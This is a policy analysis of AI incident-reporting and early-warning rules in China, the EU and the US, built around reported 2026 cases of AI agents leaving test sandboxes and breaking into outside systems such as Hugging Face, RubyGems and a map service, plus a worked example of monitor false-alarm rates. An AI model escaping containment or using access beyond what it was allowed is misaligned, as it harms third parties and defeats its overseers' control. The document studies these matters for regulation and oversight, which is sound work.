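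Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, presented the CAC's list of five risks at a press conference on 1 September. Global Times reported the five as flaws inherent in the technology, loss of control over models, the changing threat from AI agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony", a complaint about other countries' export controls and influence. Most of this is too general to act on, but the warning about agents such as OpenClaw is more specific. These agents run with high privileges on a user's own machine and can execute commands and open files. Wang said attackers could turn them into tools for stealing information, and that many of their plugins carry security risks. A company could respond by, for example, restricting which plugins its staff install.

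Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a CAC magazine. He called for a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted the authorities to close loopholes promptly and publish regular guides to prevention, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). His request suggests that China did not already have a platform that met his needs. The first danger in his article is political, with hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, and the second is cyberattacks. If officials build the platform around his list, its staff may spend much of their time on speech and have less attention for alerts about runaway agents.

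### The European Union

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, under a written plan, to check that it still complies with the Act. Under another article, a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Together these duties would form a proper alert system, but the EU has postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The duties also concern systems on the market, so they would hardly cover a laboratory's own tests.

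Article 90 concerns general-purpose models and has applied since 2 August 2026. It allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, to send the office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for being classed as a systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact point at the provider. The Commission may then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model itself.

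As written, Article 90 is the clearest provision for early warning in the three jurisdictions, because it names a sender, the grounds for an alert and a recipient with legal powers. Its weakness is that the panel's experts have no standing access to a developer's logs. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but they must already know enough to ask. No qualified alert appears to have become public by mid-October 2026, though the panel may have sent one, since Article 90 does not require publication.

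### The United States

American officials get most of their warnings by testing models before release. NIST's AI centre runs these tests under voluntary agreements, so the risks it can warn about depend on which developers give it access and how early.

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed a separate voluntary framework, which the president had ordered on 2 June, but it did not publish the text. The government would get access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to 世界新聞網's *白宮閉門會議敲定「AI監督框架」全球關注*, which relays reporting by Axios. The tests of advanced cyber abilities and the threshold that brings a model under the order are secret, and officials share them with developers only where they think it appropriate. There is a case for secrecy if the tests would show an attacker what to try, but a developer that hasn't been told the threshold can't easily warn the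 government that its model is approaching it.

Thirty days before release is also late for a government to first see a model. By then it would have missed much of the training and evaluation period, when the Medicare breach and Anthropic's break-ins happened.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must provide a confidential channel for submitting them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

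What happens once a summary arrives is less clear. The same section of the law requires the office to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but doesn't require it to review the summaries. It also lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but doesn't mention passing on the summaries. Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, but a warning that stays with a few officials at a state disaster agency can't help a company whose systems an AI agent is about to enter.

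### False alarms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 in every 1,000 runs of an AI agent is dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs, but it also flags 2% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 runs it would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

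Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, or about 1 in 22. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (d × c) / (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of runs that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe runs that it flags.

Most of the monitor's alerts are false, even though it looks accurate, because safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1 and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the safe runs. Catching every dangerous run would barely help, since only about 1 alert in 21 would then be real. Cutting the false flag rate to 0.1% would help far more, making about half of the alerts real.

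The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common dangerous runs are. In the British test that went wrong in July, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. If those count as the dangerous runs, about four out of five of the same monitor's alerts would have been correct. Alerts are therefore most reliable in deliberately risky tests, and a laboratory that quotes results from such a test may badly overstate how reliable its alerts will be in ordinary use.

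An authority that received all 2,093 alerts would soon stop reading them. The developer should get them first, because it has the logs and can pause a suspicious run with little disruption. A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the number to about 130 alerts, which an authority could handle. About 90 of those would be real, but the second check would miss five more dangerous runs. These figures depend on the two checks making mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both rely on similar models.

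Sending alerts to the developer first only works if someone there is looking, and in the Hugging Face case apparently nobody was. So a few kinds of alert should go directly to the authority and the owner of the affected system, such as those triggered when an agent contacts a canary or an outside network it has no reason to use. Such contact is strong evidence of a problem because it should almost never happen in a safe run. Other potential victims need warnings about what current agents can do and how to keep them out. A government body that tests many companies' models is well placed to write these.

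### Official warnings before the July break-in

Officials had published warnings about events like the Hugging Face break-in, but apparently nobody alerted Hugging Face itself. Framework 2.0 described a loss-of-control scenario ten months before the attack, and the Chinese policy on agents mentioned the risk two months before. Both described a type of danger rather than a particular developer or test. OpenAI, an American company, also had little reason to think Chinese guidance was meant for it.

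The president's order of 2 June shows that the White House was worried about the cyber abilities of new models. Officials completed the resulting framework three weeks after the attack, and the EU's Article 90 began to apply at almost the same time. Only California's summaries were already in place when the attack happened. OpenAI may have sent one that discussed agents escaping from tests, but the public would not know because of the confidentiality rules. Wang Lihong's list, Chen Yixin's article and Framework 3.0 all came after the attack.

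The most specific warnings before the attack on Hugging Face could have come from earlier incidents: Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations from April on, the Gemini breach in May and the Medicare breach in June. Each showed that an agent in training or testing could reach a real outside system, but none was public when the attack began. If the laboratories had found and reported them within days, other developers would have had reason to check their test networks, and a government could have told companies like Hugging Face what to look for.

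## Reporting duties in China

China bases its AI reporting duties on cybersecurity law, which covers damage to networks and data, and content law, which covers what an AI service shows the public. If the break-ins described earlier had happened at a Chinese laboratory, these laws would have determined whether it had to tell anyone. By late November 2026, China did not appear to have adopted a regulation specifically on AI incidents.

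China may introduce a duty to report AI incidents. The State Council called for faster work on AI law in its 2026 legislative plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the economic planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to use, and that developers and operators should be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. His plans, as reported in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, include transition periods for companies, but no deadline for reporting an incident and no authority to receive the reports. In a draft policy opened for comment on 26 November, the National Data Administration asks AI companies to set up emergency procedures and complaint channels, but the text in ITHome's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制*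 (2026) contains no duty to report incidents to the state.

Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the state research institute CAICT, wrote on Xinhuanet in October that China should improve its mechanisms for reporting incidents and make clear who is responsible for the safety of high-risk training and tests. Such a call from a state researcher suggests that the existing rules are inadequate.

### The cybersecurity measures

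The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set the strictest deadlines. China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already contained the main duties to report, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out. The measures specify when, how and to whom to report.

The reporting duties apply to "network operators" in China. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network so broadly that this covers nearly any company with computers, including foreign-owned companies and AI laboratories. Operators must report incidents in the top three of the four severity grades.

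| Operator | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Onward report, if the incident is major or particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The department that protects infrastructure in that sector, and the police | To the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central state bodies and units directly under them | 2 hours | The body's own cyberspace office | To the CAC within 1 hour |
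| All others | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace office | To the CAC within 1 hour |

Operators are supposed to report before these deadlines if they can. A company falls under the one-hour limit only if the authorities have notified it that it runs critical infrastructure, so most AI laboratories probably have four hours. The CAC's December 2023 draft would have given every operator one hour. Operators in regulated industries must also follow their own regulator's reporting rules, and anyone who suspects a crime must tell the police.

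If a retailer finds at 9:00 that an AI agent has leaked the personal information of 2 million customers, the incident is "relatively large" and the retailer must tell the provincial cyberspace office by 13:00. If the leak affects 12 million people, the incident is "major" and the CAC must be told by 14:00. By comparison, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

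The reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. The measures don't say explicitly when it starts, but in *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, Latham & Watkins expects it to start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and Zhong Lun also counts from detection. The Cybersecurity Law partly addresses this gap by requiring operators to monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months, but keeping logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

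A full first report has to cover:

- the organisation and the affected system
- the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm, the steps taken so far and their effect, with details of any ransom demand
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could do
- a preliminary analysis of the cause
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers, their route in and the weaknesses they used
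- planned next steps and requests for help
- what the operator has done to protect the scene.

An operator that can't yet determine the cause or likely consequences may send only the first two items and add the rest later. CBL Translations gives a 24-hour limit for the additions, while both law firms say only that they must be prompt. An operator that finishes within a day will satisfy either version. Reporting in stages suits AI incidents because a company may not be able to tell at first whether an agent misbehaved on its own or was hijacked.

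The operator must then report any important new findings immediately. It must also send a summary within 30 days of closing the case, covering the causes, the response, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learnt. A long investigation can therefore delay the summary for months.

The measures set no fines and rely on penalties in other laws. Under the Cybersecurity Law in force until the end of 2025, an operator that failed to report an incident faced a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refused to comply, or if the failure endangered network security, the fine was 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to a penalty schedule from Beijing's Public Security Bureau. The manager responsible could be fined 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The amended law, in force since January 2026, raised the fines.

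The Personal Information Protection Law is far harsher. It allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, and the authorities can close a business or bar its managers from senior posts. But it applies only where personal information is involved, so a laboratory that hid a leak of customer records would risk much heavier penalties than one that hid an agent's intrusion into a factory's control system, even if the intrusion was more dangerous. The measures set heavier penalties for both the company and the people responsible when late, incomplete or false reports lead to serious consequences.

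Article 11 offers leniency only to an operator that had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. Even then, the authorities decide whether to reduce the penalty or waive it. A company with weak protections has the most to hide, but the article does not promise it leniency for reporting quickly.

The measures also fit the victim of an attack better than its source. The report covers the affected system, possible attackers and ransom demands, all of which a victim would know about. If a laboratory's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the incident if it was serious enough. The laboratory is a network operator too, but it doesn't operate the network that was harmed, and the measures only encourage outsiders to report. The authorities could easily receive a report from the hospital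 about an unknown attacker and nothing from the laboratory, which would have the logs.

### Unlawful content

China's rules on AI services include duties to report certain content. The algorithm rules of 2022 require providers of recommendation services to report unlawful information they discover. They also require providers to set up systems for handling security incidents, but the clause that Convergence Analysis quotes concerns the company's own procedures and doesn't require a report. The deep synthesis rules, which have covered deepfakes and similar material since January 2023, extend the reporting duty to "illegal or negative information".

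Article 14 of the generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, goes further by requiring providers to correct the model, for instance by further training, as well as remove and report illegal content. If a provider finds a user employing the service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the activity.

Article 14 sets no deadline in hours and no minimum amount of harm. A single illegal image triggers it, while the cybersecurity measures normally require a report of a personal information leak only if it affects more than a million people. Content law can therefore cover some misbehaviour that cybersecurity law does not. If a public chatbot in China sent the police a false homicide tip, as an Anthropic model did in Philadelphia, it would not damage a network, but the tip might well be illegal content.

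The generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a laboratory's internal tests.

### Software flaws

Since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment have also had to report newly discovered vulnerabilities in their products within two days, even if no one has been harmed. They report to a platform run by the industry ministry, which shares the reports with the police and China's computer emergency team. The rule also forbids giving details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier. Foreign critics worry that Chinese intelligence could exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them.

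The other duty comes from regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025. A company that finds a security defect, vulnerability or similar risk in a network product or service must report it within 24 hours if the risk threatens national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins consider this duty broader than the incident measures because it covers risks that have not yet led to an incident.

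### An agent that leaves its sandbox

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased agent. The agent finds a flaw in its sandbox, reaches the open internet and tries to log in to three companies' servers. All three attempts fail, and nothing is damaged. Does the laboratory have to report this?

On a narrow reading, China's reporting duties don't cover the agent's failed login. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defines an incident as one that harms a network, system or data and also has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. A failed login does neither. The duties covering illegal content and marketed products don't apply either, because the agent hasn't produced such content for the public and the laboratory's sandbox isn't on the market.

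On a wider reading, the 24-hour duty could cover the escape. The agent's ability to get past its controls is arguably a security defect, and an agent that attacks strangers' servers could threaten the public interest. If the flaw was in a sandbox product that the laboratory also sells, the vulnerability rule applies too. If another company supplied the sandbox, that supplier must report the flaw once it learns of it. An event has to meet the definition of an incident before anyone grades its severity. The grades' open-ended criteria, which mention serious threats to national security and social order, therefore cannot by themselves make the escape reportable.

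The narrow reading is better for an unreleased model, since the wider one requires treating an internal experiment as a product or service. The narrow reading is much weaker if the laboratory already sells access to the same model, because the defect is then in something customers use. In that case a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to report. Even so, the vulnerability rule requires only a description of the software flaw, so the report could omit the more worrying fact that the agent went looking for one.

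In a similar case, Swarmchasers, a group of AI safety researchers from several countries, reported on 14 October 2026 that agents apparently running on Tencent's cloud had left a sandbox between 28 September and 8 October. The agents tried 2,818 times to get data, such as the most commonly used entrances to parks and zoos, from Alibaba's map service, Amap. They did this by using a public security-scanning service to run code and browser commands remotely. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main defences against bots, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为* (2026).

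Two days later Tencent's AI division confirmed that third-party models on its platform had browsed the web unexpectedly. It said it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination and was tightening network access and its monitoring of agents. The incident measures almost certainly required no report, because nothing suggests that Amap suffered enough damage to trigger them. Whether the 24-hour duty applied is less certain because Tencent offers its cloud to customers, but zoo entrances have little to do with national security. Neither Tencent nor the authorities are known to have said whether anyone filed a report.

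Twenty organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, launched a voluntary pledge on AI agents in November. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约* (2026) describes commitments to assess risks, monitor agents and cut them off automatically when they behave abnormally, but mentions no commitment to report such behaviour.

### Does the system reach frontier risks?

Some researchers, including those at Concordia AI, think China's system is expanding to cover the risks of frontier models. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. In 2024, when the incident measures were still a draft, Convergence Analysis expected that if a frontier model caused an outage or loss on the scale the draft described, the operator would have to report it like any other incident. It also saw the draft partly as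 preparation for advanced AI.

Recent official statements support this view. In September, the CAC's Wang Lihong urged particular vigilance about models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to The Standard. The preface to TC260's Framework 3.0 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may move beyond human control.

Sceptics think the duties are aimed mainly at content and state security. When the CAC issued the incident measures, an engineer at China's computer emergency team justified them by pointing to persistent hacking groups and frequent data leaks, according to Zhong Lun. The state security minister has listed six AI dangers: threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological dominance, strain on social governance and military change, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The list does not include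 an AI system escaping its developer's control.

The sceptics are right about the duties that bind companies today. Concordia's case rests largely on guidance, official speeches and a draft mandatory standard for agents. These are good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, and the law may well follow. For now, a Chinese laboratory's duty to report an escaped agent is clear only after it has done substantial damage, and perhaps not even then if the damage is on someone else's network.

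Very little public evidence shows how these duties work in practice. The CAC does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received under the incident measures, or an account of any AI incident that a company reported. The figures from its clean-up campaign cover what the authorities removed, so they don't show whether companies report their own failures.

Companies may be filing reports confidentially, but the public learned from outsiders about both Chinese cases described so far: Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox and the agents on Tencent's cloud.

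## Reporting duties in the European Union

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China relies on cybersecurity and content law, whereas the EU wrote its duties into the AI Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office. Only the second duty had practical effect in 2026, because the EU had postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

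### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Its provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. As the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* puts it, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit depends on the harm:

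- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

As worded, these limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the article as starting the time only once the provider has also found a likely causal link. The two start dates could be weeks apart if the cause is hard to find. The stricter reading fits the wording better, but an event is a "serious incident" only if the AI system led to it, so a provider that doesn't yet suspect its system can fairly claim not to be aware of one.

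The deadline can also run from when the deployer learns of an incident, because the article counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose a bank finds on 1 March that a credit-scoring model it bought has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, but tells the supplier only on 12 March. On a literal reading, the supplier must report by 16 March, though it would surely argue for 27 March. Article 26(5) is meant to prevent such delays by requiring deployers to tell the provider immediately.

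A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is sensible for AI because quick retraining could destroy the best evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification and immediately inform the Commission of any serious incident.

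If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a listed system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The same limit applies to medical devices, so the maker of a diagnostic system that contributes to a patient's death would report the death under medical device law instead.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reporting duties. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template almost eight weeks late, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Companies need a final version because, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, the Act leaves many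 terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague. The draft treats the permanence of damage as one factor in whether harm to property is serious. For environmental harm, it refers to older directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage.

A provider that fails to report could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. Fines are unlikely soon because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

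Online copies of Article 73 still give 2 August 2026 as its start date. That may be formally correct, because the article is in a different chapter from the rules that define high-risk systems. But if those rules don't yet apply, no company is legally the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 73 applies to no one. If a welfare office discovered today that its screening model discriminated against an ethnic group, the AI Act would probably not require the supplier to report it.

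### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under it until 2 August 2026. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

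The article sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act, does. Its chapter on safety and security has the same deadlines as Article 73 for critical infrastructure (2 days), deaths (10 days) and other serious harm (15 days). It adds a deadline of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights by a person or by the model itself. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

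According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta did not sign. It must still report without undue delay, but it can dispute how many days that allows. A signatory doesn't break the law merely by missing a deadline, though it would struggle to defend a delay longer than it had agreed to.

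The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. It also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for companies not to report, but protects them much less than immunity would, because the AI Office can still investigate what they report.

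### Data protection, network security and finance

An AI incident can also trigger older reporting duties, which have much shorter deadlines.

| Law | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2, the network security directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, if the incident is significant | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
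| DORA, the financial sector's rules on digital resilience | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, if the incident is major | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |

As in China, these laws mostly require the victim to report. If a laboratory's AI agent broke into a French hospital and copied patient records, the hospital would have to warn the cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours and the data protection authority within 72. If the laboratory had signed the Code, it would have five days to tell the AI Office. Three authorities would then have reports of the same event, but the hospital might not mention AI in either of its reports.

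In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under several of these laws. That proposal is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties, and the entry point does not appear to be operating yet.

### What OpenAI reported

The Hugging Face break-in was the first real test of Article 55. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. On 23 July, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission and described their cooperation as good, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. If the Code's five-day limit ran from 20 July, OpenAI met it. Anthropic also told the Commission about its three break-ins before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic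 after rogue AI agent hacks*.

It is hard to argue that OpenAI's reporting period started earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at the company had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet. But a model leaving its sandbox without causing serious harm is not a serious incident under the Act. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report for more than six weeks before the attack, when a report might have done the most good.

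The record on two other incidents is less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as their own message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he wouldn't say when. Bénin Web TV took him to mean a report about the wiki incident.

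Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems, a software registry that OpenAI's agents had targeted in May. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, which would make the accounts consistent.

The independent researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the alleged exploit attempts. Euractiv suspects that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible under the Act, since edits to a wiki are not obviously serious harm to property, but it leaves the public dependent on outsiders to find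 incidents that the company doesn't report. Members of the EU's scientific panel told the Commission in October that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack caused none of the harms that the definition lists. The most plausible is serious harm to property, since the agents downloaded private source code. But copying code does not destroy it, and the draft guidance on Article 73 suggests that lasting damage counts for more. A leak of personal data would be a stronger reason to apply the definition, but the paper notes that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

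Under the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could ask why legislators listed four kinds of harm in the definition of a serious incident and left out cyberattacks. In the Commission's favour, that definition was written for AI systems and fits general-purpose models poorly. Cyberattacks are also among the main reasons for regulating these models, so a reporting duty that excluded most of them would make little sense.

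*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This doubt matters less for OpenAI, which accepted the five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches when it signed the Code. If one of Meta's models did the same, Meta could dispute that it had to report the incident at all.

The other objection rests on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to such work and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

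The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament think the current rules don't cover testing. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The virus comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show what the law covers now. The exclusion depends on whether the activity happens before the model is on the market, and its wording does not mention where the effects are felt.

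The Commission has better arguments. One of the models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which EFE distinguishes from a more advanced model that was still unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion may not protect OpenAI's use of it, even though the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their models. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

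### The AI Office's inquiry

Several news outlets reported in October 2026 that the EU had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, the EU had not opened formal proceedings against either company. The AI Office had sent them requests for information, which are a preliminary step.

The Commission sent the first such requests under the Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included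 whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 14 October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, so the October reports may combine the general questions from August with later questions about the break-ins. If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few.

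Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

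The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, which of them affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission relies on that failure, it could fine both companies without deciding whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

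## Reporting duties in the United States

In the United States, only state laws require AI developers in general to report incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Congress had passed no law requiring it.

### California's SB 53

The duty to report applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

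A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute's wording, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the shorter deadline applies only if danger remains, so a developer whose model has injured someone but no longer threatens anyone has 15 days. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), however, describes the shorter deadline as applying to incidents that involve death or serious injury.

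The report can be very short. It has to give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. China, by contrast, requires a preliminary analysis of the cause and a final summary with lessons learnt.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. That is a weakness, given that independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI had not formally reported in Europe.

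California's public records law does not apply to the reports. The office or the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have little way to tell whether the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

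A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option must tell the office. If it then fails to meet the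 federal standard, it breaks California law.

If Congress required developers to report the same incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, California could accept those reports instead of requiring its own. Its attorney general could still sue a company that missed the federal deadline. The California clause that allows this also covers federal guidance, so even a voluntary federal document could become binding on a developer that chose to follow it. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies would be a poor substitute for California's rules because it covers control incidents, a different category, and leaves reporting to the companies.

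### New York and Illinois

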